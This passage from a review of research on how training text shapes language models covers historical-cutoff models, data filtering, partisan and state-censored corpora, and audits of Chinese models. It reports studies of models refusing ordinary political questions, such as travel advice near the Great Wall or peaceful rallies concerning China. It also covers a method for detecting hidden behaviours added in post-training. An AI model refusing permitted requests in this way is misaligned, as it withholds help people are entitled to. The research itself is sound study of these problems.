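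The chat version still missed about two thirds of the events. One likely reason is that many facts appear in few documents. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Accuracy rose with the count across several models and sets of questions, and fell when a model was retrained without the relevant documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on the rarest. Giving the model relevant documents along with the question reduced the problem.

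Narrowing a training library matters more for minority positions than for famous contrarian ones. A library that still holds thousands of pages on the flat earth has lost little on that subject. But if it held twelve pages on a small church's rules for its day of rest and now holds two, a model trained on it may no longer be able to state those rules.

### Learning to program from a few examples

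There was no Python in 1930, so Levine and colleagues could use it to test whether a model can pick up an entirely new kind of writing from its prompt. They used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem and solved a problem if any attempt worked. They tested pairs of historical and modern models of increasing size.

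The historical models did far worse than the modern ones, which were trained on web text that includes code. The historical models did improve with size, but slowly. Levine and colleagues published the scores as a chart, without exact numbers. Every correct program from the historical models was either one simple line, such as a program that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

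Their best example concerns a cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a word by moving every letter five places along the alphabet. With the letters numbered from 0 to 25, the rule is

encoded = (original + 5) mod 26

so that x, which is 23, becomes 28 − 26 = 2, or c. The task was to write the function that reverses this. talkie copied the encoding function and changed the plus to a minus, which is correct.

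Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. It may well, since books from before 1931 contain plenty of algebra and many ciphers. But a single success in 100 attempts is weak evidence. A model with a 1% chance of getting a problem right by luck on each attempt would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting it right at least once. Flipping one sign is also a small edit that might come up by chance.

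The result fits fairly well with O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test, where the filtered models had to find an answer in the English prose of a biology abstract. talkie had to produce something new in a notation that appeared in its prompt but not in its training text, and it produced only small variations on the examples. Models seem to use material in the prompt less well as it gets further from their training text and as the task requires more than looking something up.

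### Later text and modern teachers

These tests are reliable only to the extent that the training data excludes text from after the cutoff. When Levine and colleagues asked an earlier, seven-billion-parameter version of talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and several of his laws, though it got some dates wrong. The 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, so it is hard to treat its reassuring answer about a second world war as a forecast made without information about the war.

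Text from after the cutoff date gets into the training data through wrong dates in library catalogues, and through new introductions and footnotes in old books. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to journals. The catalogue listed some long-running journals under the year of their first issue, so the filter accepted volumes printed decades later. As a result, the model had some knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

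The known leaks are small. Talkie's chat version showed real knowledge of about nine of 1,025 events after 1930 (0.9%), and could not correctly date any of them. Such leaks are little threat to the Python test, because a few stray pages about Roosevelt don't teach programming. They are a greater concern for questions about attitudes. Luo's team points out that values from after the cutoff could also leak in, and are much harder to detect than a president's name.

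Post-training adds more modern influence. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers and trained talkie towards the ones Claude preferred, which raised its average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A last round used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They admit that this shapes talkie's behaviour anachronistically, and after the process the smaller version answered in numbered lists like those in modern web articles. If the chat version writes a balanced essay on a disputed subject, it may have learned that balance from Claude.

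Luo's team avoided this by accepting only answers whose words came from a passage printed before 1914, apart from a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Their chat models recalled far fewer events than talkie did, but they are smaller and were trained on less text, so the stricter method may not be the cause.

A third family of models, Ranke-4B, comes from a team of economic historians. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a similar corpus and models for Polish, the Ranke-4B models have four billion parameters, 80 billion tokens of training text and cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Team members Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain the reason for building them in an essay in *History LLMs*, arguing that a modern model cannot forget what came later, whatever the prompt, just as a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot forget the war that followed. They say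 that models with a fixed cutoff reproduce a period's beliefs and uncertainties more reliably, but the essay gives no measurements.

On the Ranke-4B project page, the 1913 model's answer to a question about the gravest dangers to peace is tensions in the Balkans or the ambitions of Austria and Germany, because newspapers of the time gave those answers. In the Hacker News discussion *On what data is it trained?*, a reader objected that text up to 1913 also includes Homer and the medieval scholastics, so it isn't clear why the answers should represent 1913. The reader may be right, given talkie's ten-day steamships. In another exchange on the forum, between vintermann and DGoettlich (2025), a member of the Ranke team explained that, to guard against leaks of later text, the team drops documents with doubtful dates, uses the latest date where there are several, and checks during training that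 the model learns facts from before the cutoff but not from after it.

### Can a broadly trained model imitate a narrow one?

Someone who wants the best case for an abandoned idea can either train a model on the writing of people who held it or ask a modern model to write as they did. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) compared these approaches in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the year, and asked it to continue them in the same style. They gave the same passages to GPT-1914, a small 774-million-parameter model they had trained only on books from 1880 to 1914.

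A separate classifier then guessed the publication date of every continuation. The team compared the spread of guesses for each model with the spread for genuine passages, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q)

P and Q are the two spreads, and the score is 0 when they are identical. GPT-1914 scored 0.006 and GPT-4o 0.310. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples of period prose didn't help (0.350), and the classifier placed most of its continuations in the twenty-first century.

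Extra training worked much better than prompting. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 0.002 after training on about two thousand period passages. People were harder to fool in a second test, which used 250 passages on subjects that people now see differently, such as beriberi, which doctors then often blamed on a fungus and now know to be a vitamin deficiency. Experts saw four answers to a question and had to pick the one from a real book. They chose the genuine passage 56% of the time, the retrained GPT-4o-mini's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10%, and that of GPT-4o-mini without the extra training 4%.

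GPT-1914 was not part of the human test. It reproduced the period's style, but its sentences often made little sense. For example, it wrote that a photographic exposure "must not exceed one second at least". So the 2025 experiments support narrow training as a way to reproduce a period's style, but not yet its thinking. Fittschen, Li and colleagues, in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, likewise found that models trained from scratch on period text kept the periods apart better than existing models with extra training.

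*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, avoiding famous works that a commercial model might have memorised. Most questions come with a description of who should be answering. One asks how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the model should answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922. Basu's own passage credits Indians, who had founded the Hindu College before Macaulay wrote his minute on education. One of the wrong answers, from a British government report, credits Macaulay. The question tests whether a model can represent a view that the colonial authorities rejected.

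Where Underwood and colleagues could read a model's probabilities, they checked whether it gave the genuine answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. talkie's base model scored highest, preferring the genuine answer on 39.5% of the fill-in-the-gap questions and 24.9% of those that ask for a passage in a given voice. A 13-billion-parameter talkie model trained on web text scored 18.2% and 13.6%. This comparison is the fairest evidence that a narrow library can represent an unusual outlook better than a broad one, because the two models are the same size. But the researchers warn that a model trained on modern text may prefer a wrong answer because it sounds modern, so part of talkie's lead may again be due to style.

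In the other method, each model wrote its own answer, and Claude models judged it. The table gives the scores out of 100. Voice combines two tasks, writing a passage that a given person or group might have written and writing a line for a fictional character. For those tasks, a score of about 90 represents a genuine period answer. The last column rates how closely the style matched the intended date.

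| Model | Filling gaps | Voice | Knowledge and inference | Date of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |

The 2025 experiment found that prompting GPT-4o doesn't work, and GPT-4o's low style score here agrees with that. Talkie still beat it on voice. But the newest OpenAI models, also trained on modern text, scored higher than talkie on every measure, including how well they matched a particular date, so the 2025 finding about GPT-4o doesn't extend to them.

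The voice scores exaggerate the difference somewhat. Underwood and colleagues checked them against human readers and found that each 10 points between two models adds about 5 percentage points to the chance that a reader prefers the higher-scoring one. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's 38.5-point lead over talkie would mean that readers prefer its answer about 69% of the time. The commercial models are also probably much larger than talkie, and they had far more elaborate post-training. No one has shown that their lead comes from the breadth of their training text rather than their size.

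The new models do use the description of the speaker. GPT-5.4's voice score fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when it was given descriptions that belonged to other questions. But the models still caricature the speakers. They put "thee" and "thou" into conversations where nobody would have used them, and make women too pious. A model that exaggerates the manners of 1880 might exaggerate the opinions too, and present a rejected view as its opponents remember it. *Chronologic* can penalise a passage that doesn't fit its supposed writer, but neither it nor any other test of period models rates the quality of the argument, so nobody knows whether talkie or GPT-6 Astra would write the better defence of miasma.

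Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that can reflect on the difference between past and present, rather than from models kept ignorant of the present. In support, they found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, could usually recognise their own weak answers. When shown one of these answers beside the genuine passage, the models chose the genuine passage 71% to 84% of the time. This is a reason to keep opponents' text in the training data as well as supporters' if the goal is to hear a contrarian view stated well.

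### Training only on text that is free to reuse

talkie's cutoff is also a licence rule. Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 because American copyright had expired on works up to then. A developer who wants a modern model without legal risk can add government documents, court opinions, openly licensed code and scientific papers, but will still have little recent journalism or fiction.

For *SILO Language Models* (2023), Min, Gururangan and colleagues built a corpus of 228 billion tokens under such a rule. Their model did well on the kinds of text the corpus covered and poorly on those it lacked. They then gave it a separate store of text, including copyrighted books and news, that it could search while writing but had never trained on. In the version that worked best outside the corpus, the program finds stored passages similar to the text so far and combines the words that came next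 in them with the model's own prediction. This closed about 90% of the gap with a model trained on the Pile, a much broader corpus. The owner of a copyrighted book could also have it removed from the store without retraining the model.

The 90% refers to predicting text, which is a limited test because a model can lower its loss on news articles by copying the next word from a similar passage, without following the argument. Still, the result suggests that much of what a narrow corpus lacks can be supplied later, at least to a model that has learned the language well from other sources.

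Later work suggests that the licence rule harms performance less than it had seemed to. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources and trained two models of seven billion parameters on it. On standard tests, these performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computation. Those tests mostly cover knowledge, reasoning and code, which are plentiful in reference works and textbooks. Scores would hardly change if the training data lacked newspaper opinion columns or forum arguments.

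### Why small models gain from quality filters and large ones lose

Developers of nearly every large model filter its training text for quality, usually on the grounds that better text makes a better model. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether this holds when computation is plentiful and text is scarce. They drew a random pool of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. One kept only English pages (28.2% of the tokens), one removed pages that repeat themselves (keeping 45.3%), and one required pages to contain at least two common words such as "the" or "with" (keeping 50.4%). The other two used complete filtering pipelines from earlier developers, RefinedWeb (keeping 13%) and DCLM-Baseline (keeping 2.1%).

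They trained models of various sizes on each version, for as many passes through the text as helped, and compared the lowest loss each version could reach. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered pool gave a higher loss than most of the filtered versions and seemed likely to stay that way. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered pool gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions after enough training. A model with a billion parameters reached the lowest loss, 3.37, on the unfiltered pool.

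The explanation that Mohri and colleagues offer is about room. They prove a version of it for a very simple network that can store only r patterns. If the patterns in the training text have strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ and so on, the best the network can do is keep the r strongest, and its added error is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

Suppose the text has two useful patterns, with strengths 3 and 1, and one junk pattern with strength 2. A model with room for only two patterns learns the strong useful one and the junk, but not the weak useful one. Filtering out the junk lets it learn both useful patterns. A model with room for three learns both even without the filter, so filtering doesn't help it. A pattern's strength depends partly on how often it occurs, so a small model loses rare patterns first. Li and colleagues propose something close to this for toxic text, and it would apply in the same way to a rarely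 expressed opinion.

That explains why junk becomes harmless, but not why the raw pool does better. The raw pool does better because filters also throw away useful text, and a large model trained on a small filtered set soon has to reread the same pages. The DCLM-Baseline recipe left only about 14 million tokens of the pool. The team repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens from the same recipe, and the raw pool still did better.

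They also deliberately added junk, some of it random strings of letters and some of it ordinary web pages with the words shuffled. Small models did worse with either kind. At 330 million parameters, every mixture with shuffled pages beat the clean pool after about 11 billion tokens of training, except the one with eight times as much shuffled text as normal text. A shuffled page about France still contains "Paris" and "capital", and a large enough model can apparently learn something from that. The random strings did almost no harm.

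Developers need not drop their filters yet. The larger the pool, the more training it takes for raw text to win. For the billion-parameter model, the raw text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through the 670-million-token pool, but it needed three passes for two billion tokens and ten for ten billion. Extending the trend to a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw text would win at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They put the largest training runs at around 5 × 10²⁶, which is 2,000 times less. With their approximation,

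computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens

four passes through the collection at 10³⁰ operations would mean a model of about 170 trillion parameters. The experiments went no higher than seven billion parameters and ten billion tokens, so the extrapolation is very long, and the team expects filtering to remain useful wherever computation is the limit.

None of the five filters was designed to remove harmful text or particular opinions, so the results may not apply to filters that are. The team measured loss on cleaned-up web text, educational pages and artificial textbooks, which tests whether messy text helps a model predict tidy, mainstream prose. Messy text might help even more with unusual prose, but the experiment didn't measure that. Longpre and colleagues found that a strict quality filter slightly improved how well their 1.5-billion-parameter models recognized toxic text, so unfiltered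 text isn't better on every measure at every model size.

### When the filter removes the right answer

Mohri and colleagues expect some text to do lasting harm to models of any size. For example, a model trained on frequent claims that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn that falsehood. They searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether the pages supported or contradicted the correct answers. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one in every subject, so they conclude that false text of this kind is fairly rare.

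They also give a formula for when a filter helps. Imagine a large model that answers a question according to the share of similar training text that gives each answer. Let P be the share that gives the right answer, a the fraction of this text that the filter keeps, and b the fraction of the wrong text that it keeps. The improvement in loss on the right answer is

−ln(P + (1 − P) · b/a)

If 90% of the text is right and the filter keeps 80% of the right text and 20% of the wrong text, the probability of the right answer rises from 90% to 97%, a relative improvement of about 8%. The gain is small because most of the text was already right.

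The same formula gives a loss when a filter follows experts who are wrong. Suppose that 5% of the medical writing of the early 1850s traced cholera to water, as John Snow did, and that a filter for medical misinformation kept 10% of the writing that did so and 90% of the rest. The formula gives −2.15, a large loss, and the model's probability for the right answer falls from one in 20 to about one in 170. A larger model would have the same problem, since under these assumptions it only reproduces the shares in its text more faithfully.

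## What happens when the training text is politically one-sided or censored?

A government can deliberately reduce a view's share of the training text by blocking websites and deleting posts, and can increase its own view's share by having many newspapers print the same article. A filter that trusts mistaken experts also reduces a correct view's share, but unintentionally. Studies of political text are more relevant to contrarian views than studies of insults or virology, because the material missing from political text is one side of an argument.

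### Extra training on one side's writing

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) took two small models already trained on ordinary text, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (which fills in missing words), and trained them further on partisan writing. They used six collections of similar size, three from news outlets (left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning) and three from Reddit communities (left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political). They removed hateful text with a classifier, so the models learned mostly from fairly civil writing.

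The researchers placed each model politically using the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives an economic score and a social score, each from −10 (left or liberal) to 10 (right or conservative). RoBERTa filled in a blank in a sentence to indicate whether it agreed with each statement. GPT-2 wrote replies, and a separate program judged whether they agreed with the statements.

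The models generally moved towards the leaning of their new text. Left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most shifts were much smaller. RoBERTa's reported average change in social score was 1.60 for Reddit and 0.64 for news. If the Reddit average ignored the direction of each shift, the six-point shift alone would make it at least 2.0 across the three collections, so opposite shifts may have cancelled out. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the scores to the extremes.

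The questionnaire records which statements a model endorses, not whether it knows the arguments against them. The next test gives more evidence of what the models could do. The team trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa on identical sets of labelled examples to detect hate speech and political misinformation. The table shows their scores for detecting hate speech against each group, where 100 is perfect.

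| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models better detect hatred of minorities and right-leaning models better detect hatred of dominant groups. The scores for minorities fit this conclusion, though they differ by only one or two points. However, the model trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored lowest of the four at detecting hatred of men, which fits the conclusion badly.

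On misinformation, each side's models were stricter with the other side's outlets and more lenient with their own. For example, the right-leaning models failed to flag a false claim by Donald Trump about record crime, and the left-leaning ones failed to flag an inaccurate claim by Bernie Sanders about water prices. One-sided training therefore made the models better at catching the opposing side's falsehoods, perhaps because partisan outlets spend so much space attacking their opponents.

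Feng's team also combined the four partisan models, and the combination detected misinformation better than the best single model (90.9 against 88.6). They attribute the improvement to the variety of perspectives. But combining models often improves accuracy anyway, and the team did not report results for a combination of four models with the same leaning.

This early experiment used two models that are tiny by current standards, and both had already been trained on a broad range of text before the partisan text was added. It therefore shows the effect of adding slanted text more than the effect of removing one side. Later work has also tried to measure the slant already present in training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) uses a language model to classify documents as left, neutral or right by their vocabulary, their positions and the issues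 they cover. Its categories follow the American parties, so they would fit a dispute about Taiwan or cholera poorly.

### Two Chinese encyclopedias

China has completely blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia since 2015, and most people there instead use Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia run by the search company Baidu. Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publication and accepts only state media as sources on sensitive subjects such as national leaders. It had 16 times as many entries as the Chinese Wikipedia in 2019, which made it attractive as training text. But it had no page on the June 1989 crackdown or on Wu'erkaixi, one of the student leaders, and an attempt to create either page returned an error.

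Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared word vectors from the two sources. A word vector is a list of numbers (here 300) that a program learns for each word, so that words used in similar company end up pointing in similar directions. To see how favourably a corpus presents a word t, they compared it with a set of positive words A and a set of negative words B:

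s(t, A, B) = average cos(t, a) − average cos(t, b)

In this formula, cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, a stands for each word in A, and b stands for each word in B. In an invented example, "election" has an average cosine of 0.3 with the positive words and 0.1 with the negative ones, so it scores 0.2.

The study used two sets of comparison words. One reflects official propaganda, with stability and prosperity as positive words and chaos and decline as negative ones. The other is a general dictionary of approving and disapproving words. The table shows the difference between the encyclopedias in standard deviations. A negative number means Baidu Baike is less favourable than Wikipedia.

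| Subject | Propaganda words | General words |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Chinese Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Dissidents | −0.91 | 0.50 |

By convention, an effect size of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The Party scored much better in Baidu Baike on both measures, and democracy scored worse. Freedom and collective action scored worse only on the propaganda words, so the corpus linked them with disorder but not with negative words in general.

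Unexpectedly, dissidents looked better on the general words in Baidu Baike, the censored encyclopedia, than in Wikipedia. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike had too little text about them for the program to learn any firm association. To check, they counted the pages that linked to each of 18 dissidents. Wikipedia had more of these pages for two thirds of them, even though it is much smaller.

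They then tested whether the choice of vectors affects a practical task. They labelled about 5,000 general news headlines as positive, negative or neutral, and trained classifiers on the positive and negative ones, once with each encyclopedia's vectors. They tested the classifiers on some 12,600 headlines about the political subjects. Overall accuracy was nearly the same. The best type of classifier got 82.8% right with Baidu Baike's vectors and 81.6% with Wikipedia's.

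The errors differed, however. With Baidu Baike's vectors, the classifiers rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively, and those about people the Party praises more positively. The Baidu Baike version of one classifier gave a negative label to a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. It also correctly gave a negative label to a headline blaming freedom for cancel culture, which the Wikipedia version got wrong. The gap for freedom shrank from 0.13 with the simplest classifier to 0.04 with the neural network. Headlines about the Party showed little reliable difference despite the large gap between the vectors, so a strong slant in what a program learns about words need not produce an equally strong slant in its output.

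Yang and Roberts admit that they can't separate the effect of censorship from the other differences between the two encyclopedias. Word vectors are also a much older and simpler technology than language models, and they represent each word with the same vector in every sentence.

### State media in everyone's training text

Five years later, both researchers were part of a larger team that studied language models directly. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether censorship in one country affects models built in another. The team collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched CulturaX, an open training corpus drawn from Common Crawl, for long passages with the same wording.

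About 3.1 million of its 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. A developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this text, because other pages had copied it.

To measure its effect, the team took Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta originally trained on very little Chinese, and trained it on up to 64,000 more documents. One version was trained on scripted news, another on state-controlled but unscripted news on similar topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. The team then gave every version the same training in following English instructions. They asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer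 or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra training made no difference, the new version's answer would be judged more favourable 50% of the time.

After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Retraining on unscripted news or ordinary web pages also raised that share, but by less. When the team asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the version retrained on web pages answered yes, while the version retrained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

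This comparison is stronger than the one between the encyclopedias because the model, the later training and the amount of new text were the same for each version. But the state media came last in training, and text near the end often has more influence than text near the beginning. Feng's experiment has the same weakness. Waight and colleagues present the result as a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely it resembles the training of a commercial model.

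For commercial models they had to rely on indirect evidence. They put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language, and asked nine research assistants which was more favourable. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions, which is close to chance. With a language model as judge, the figure for China was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

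The same pattern appeared across 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more often a model's answers about that country's government were more favourable in the local language than in English. In an update for Good Authority, the team reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries, so it persists in newer models.

These audits are correlational, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. People may also write more warmly about their own government without being told to. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* took a different approach, using a classifier that distinguishes sanitised from unsanitised Chinese text with 91% accuracy, and found signs of censorship in the output of every model it tested. Such bias can arise without deliberate manipulation. Fortune (2026) reports no evidence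 that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American models, and Waight's team believes that the influence so far has been unintentional.

### Refusals and false answers in Chinese models

Models developed in China are trained on the same media, and their output is also regulated. The government's August 2023 measures require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and require companies to pass a security assessment before releasing many services to the public.

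In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, four from China and five from the United States. The questions covered events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, topics in Human Rights Watch reports, and individual Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. For nearly every model, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

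With Chinese prompts, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also generally shorter, even when refusals were excluded.

Accuracy differed less clearly between the Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, but BaiChuan's and ChatGLM's were about 8%, within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. BaiChuan's figure may understate how often its answers were wrong, because refusals evidently don't count as inaccurate. If the percentages refer to all responses, about a fifth of the answers BaiChuan did give were completely inaccurate (8.3 out of 39.8).

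Pan and Xu describe different kinds of false answer. Asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, one Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Asked about Wei Jingsheng, another dissident, a model replied that no official information in China identified him as a democracy activist. An answer about internet censorship omitted the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign sites, and praised the government for managing the internet lawfully.

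Omissions of this kind are harder to count than refusals. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) looked for both by asking 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Both appeared across the range of models and were mostly tailored to the developer's home audience. A model typically either refused or left things out, rarely both, so a comparison based only on refusals would miss some of the censored models.

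### Where did the answer go?

When a model fails to answer, the user may see the same apology whether the relevant text was missing from pretraining, post-training taught the model to avoid the subject, or separate software on the company's servers blocked the question or the reply.

Companies in China evidently work on more than one of these stages. Pan and Xu cite an official report that, during a 2025 campaign in Beijing, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other firms improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. A guardrail that flags political topics, such as the Qwen3Guard model that Stranisci and colleagues audited, can be used at more than one stage.

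The cause matters to anyone who builds on such a model, because a foreign company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines avoids the server's filter but still gets the gaps in the training text and the behavior learned in post-training. The table lists the results to expect from several tests if only one cause were at work.

| Test | Missing text | Post-training | Filter on the service |
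|---|---|---|---|
| Run the downloaded model privately | Problem remains | Problem remains | Problem disappears |
| Question the base model | Problem remains | Problem disappears | Problem disappears |
| Ask in another language | Problem shrinks if that language has the text | Depends on the languages used in post-training | Depends on the filter |
| Retrain the assistant to answer, without teaching it the facts | Answers stay vague or false | Correct answers return | No filter to test |

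An easy way to test whether censored training text causes refusals is to ask the same questions in another language, but the results are hard to interpret. Pan and Xu reasoned that if censored Chinese text caused the refusals, the models should refuse less in English. The models did refuse less, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Missing text therefore can't easily explain the whole difference between Chinese and American models, though a developer could also have filtered its English text.

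Pan and Xu's other comparisons support the same conclusion. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which is evidence against a general lack of skill or resources as the cause. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was released before the 2023 measures took effect. But it also had academic origins, and one early model isn't enough to show what the rules changed. The researchers questioned the models through programming interfaces, so they could not always tell a model's own refusal from a block by the server. Some questions seem to have been blocked because of an association with a sensitive topic. For example, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rocks carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong.

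Changing only the country in a request shows more clearly that politics triggers refusals. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese models refuse otherwise identical requests more often when the activity concerns China than when it concerns a foreign or fictional place. They are especially likely to refuse requests to mobilise people, even peacefully and in support of the government. The gap also appears in models with openly available parameters. The paper does not claim to separate the causes, but a model that will draft an appeal for a rally in an invented country presumably has the skill to draft one for China, so unwillingness is a better explanation than ignorance for this kind of request.

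Comparing Qwen models with their base versions gives more direct evidence. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to reproduce the assistant version's internal activity on harmless text, then looked for subjects on which the two still differed. Politically sensitive questions about China showed the largest difference of any group. The same procedure found no such difference between the base and assistant versions of Llama 2. So the special treatment of these questions probably entered during Qwen's post-training, whether or not Alibaba intended it. However, the method doesn't test whether the base model would answer the questions correctly.

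Models trained on one-sided or censored text also seem to still recognize political subjects, which they must do in order to avoid them. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that models which all detected the same political content answered it in very different ways. Changing the language of the prompt changed their answers but not whether they detected the content.

Retraining would settle more cases because, as O'Brien and colleagues found, it undoes post-training safeguards much faster than it restores missing knowledge. If a model gave a correct account of Liu Xiaobo after retraining on a few hundred frank answers about other subjects, the model must already have contained that information. Pan and Xu included a version of Llama 2 retrained to refuse less, but ordinary Llama 2 rarely refused their questions, so there was little to restore.

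### Does a one-sided model know the other side?

The evidence is strongest for favouritism. GPT-4o praises the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English, even though it has learned the less flattering account that it gives in English. Its answer depends on which part of its training text the question draws on. Someone who asks only in Chinese may never see the difference.

The models also give wrong descriptions, which don't all seem to have the same cause. The claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist resembles the answers about botulism from models that had not been trained on medicine, so it may well come from missing text. But the reply about Wei Jingsheng appeals to official information, which reads like a learned evasion. Some errors are ordinary mistakes, since even the American models got 6% to 10% of their answers completely wrong.

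A model is most likely to lack information about a subject when censors remove that subject altogether. Pan and Xu distinguish protests and dissidents, which Chinese censors suppress entirely, from subjects such as Taiwan, where they suppress only certain opinions. A model trained only on the resulting text would probably learn a good deal about Taiwan, all of it from one side, and the text might never mention the dissident Wu'erkaixi. The thin vectors for dissidents learned from Baidu Baike are consistent with this. But Feng's and Waight's teams both started from models already trained on broader text, so neither could show how a modern language model trained only on censored text would behave.

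Neither team asked a one-sided model to argue for the other side. Feng's models had become better at detecting falsehoods from the other side, but that doesn't show they could write a defence of its views that its supporters would accept. Researchers could test this ability by asking the Llama 2 model trained on scripted news for the best argument that China is an autocracy, then asking people who hold that view to judge the result.

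## Can today's assistants argue for positions that most people reject?

An assistant may argue an unpopular position badly even if the argument appeared many times in its pretraining text, because post-training also shapes what it writes. A developer who rewards careful, agreeable answers could make unpopular ones rare without removing anything from that text. Researchers can see how much post-training contributes by comparing the assistant with the base model it was built from. Both learned from the same pretraining text, so a filter on that text can't explain a difference between them.

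### Three measures of viewpoint handling

People who call an assistant narrow-minded may mean any of three faults, and each needs its own test. Suppose, for example, that 5% of the adults in some country believe it is wrong to have children.

One possible fault is that the model's answers don't match the spread of opinion in a population. If a tester asked whether it is wrong to have children, a model that matched this country would answer yes about 5% of the time.

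A tester could also check for a lack of variety across repeated answers, for example by asking 50 times for a reason not to have children and counting the different reasons. A model that mentioned the cost of housing every time would do badly, however sensible that reason is.

The model may also fail to make the best case for an assigned side. A tester can check for this by asking the model for the strongest argument that having children is wrong, then asking people who hold that view to judge it. This test comes closest to measuring what a student preparing for a debate needs.

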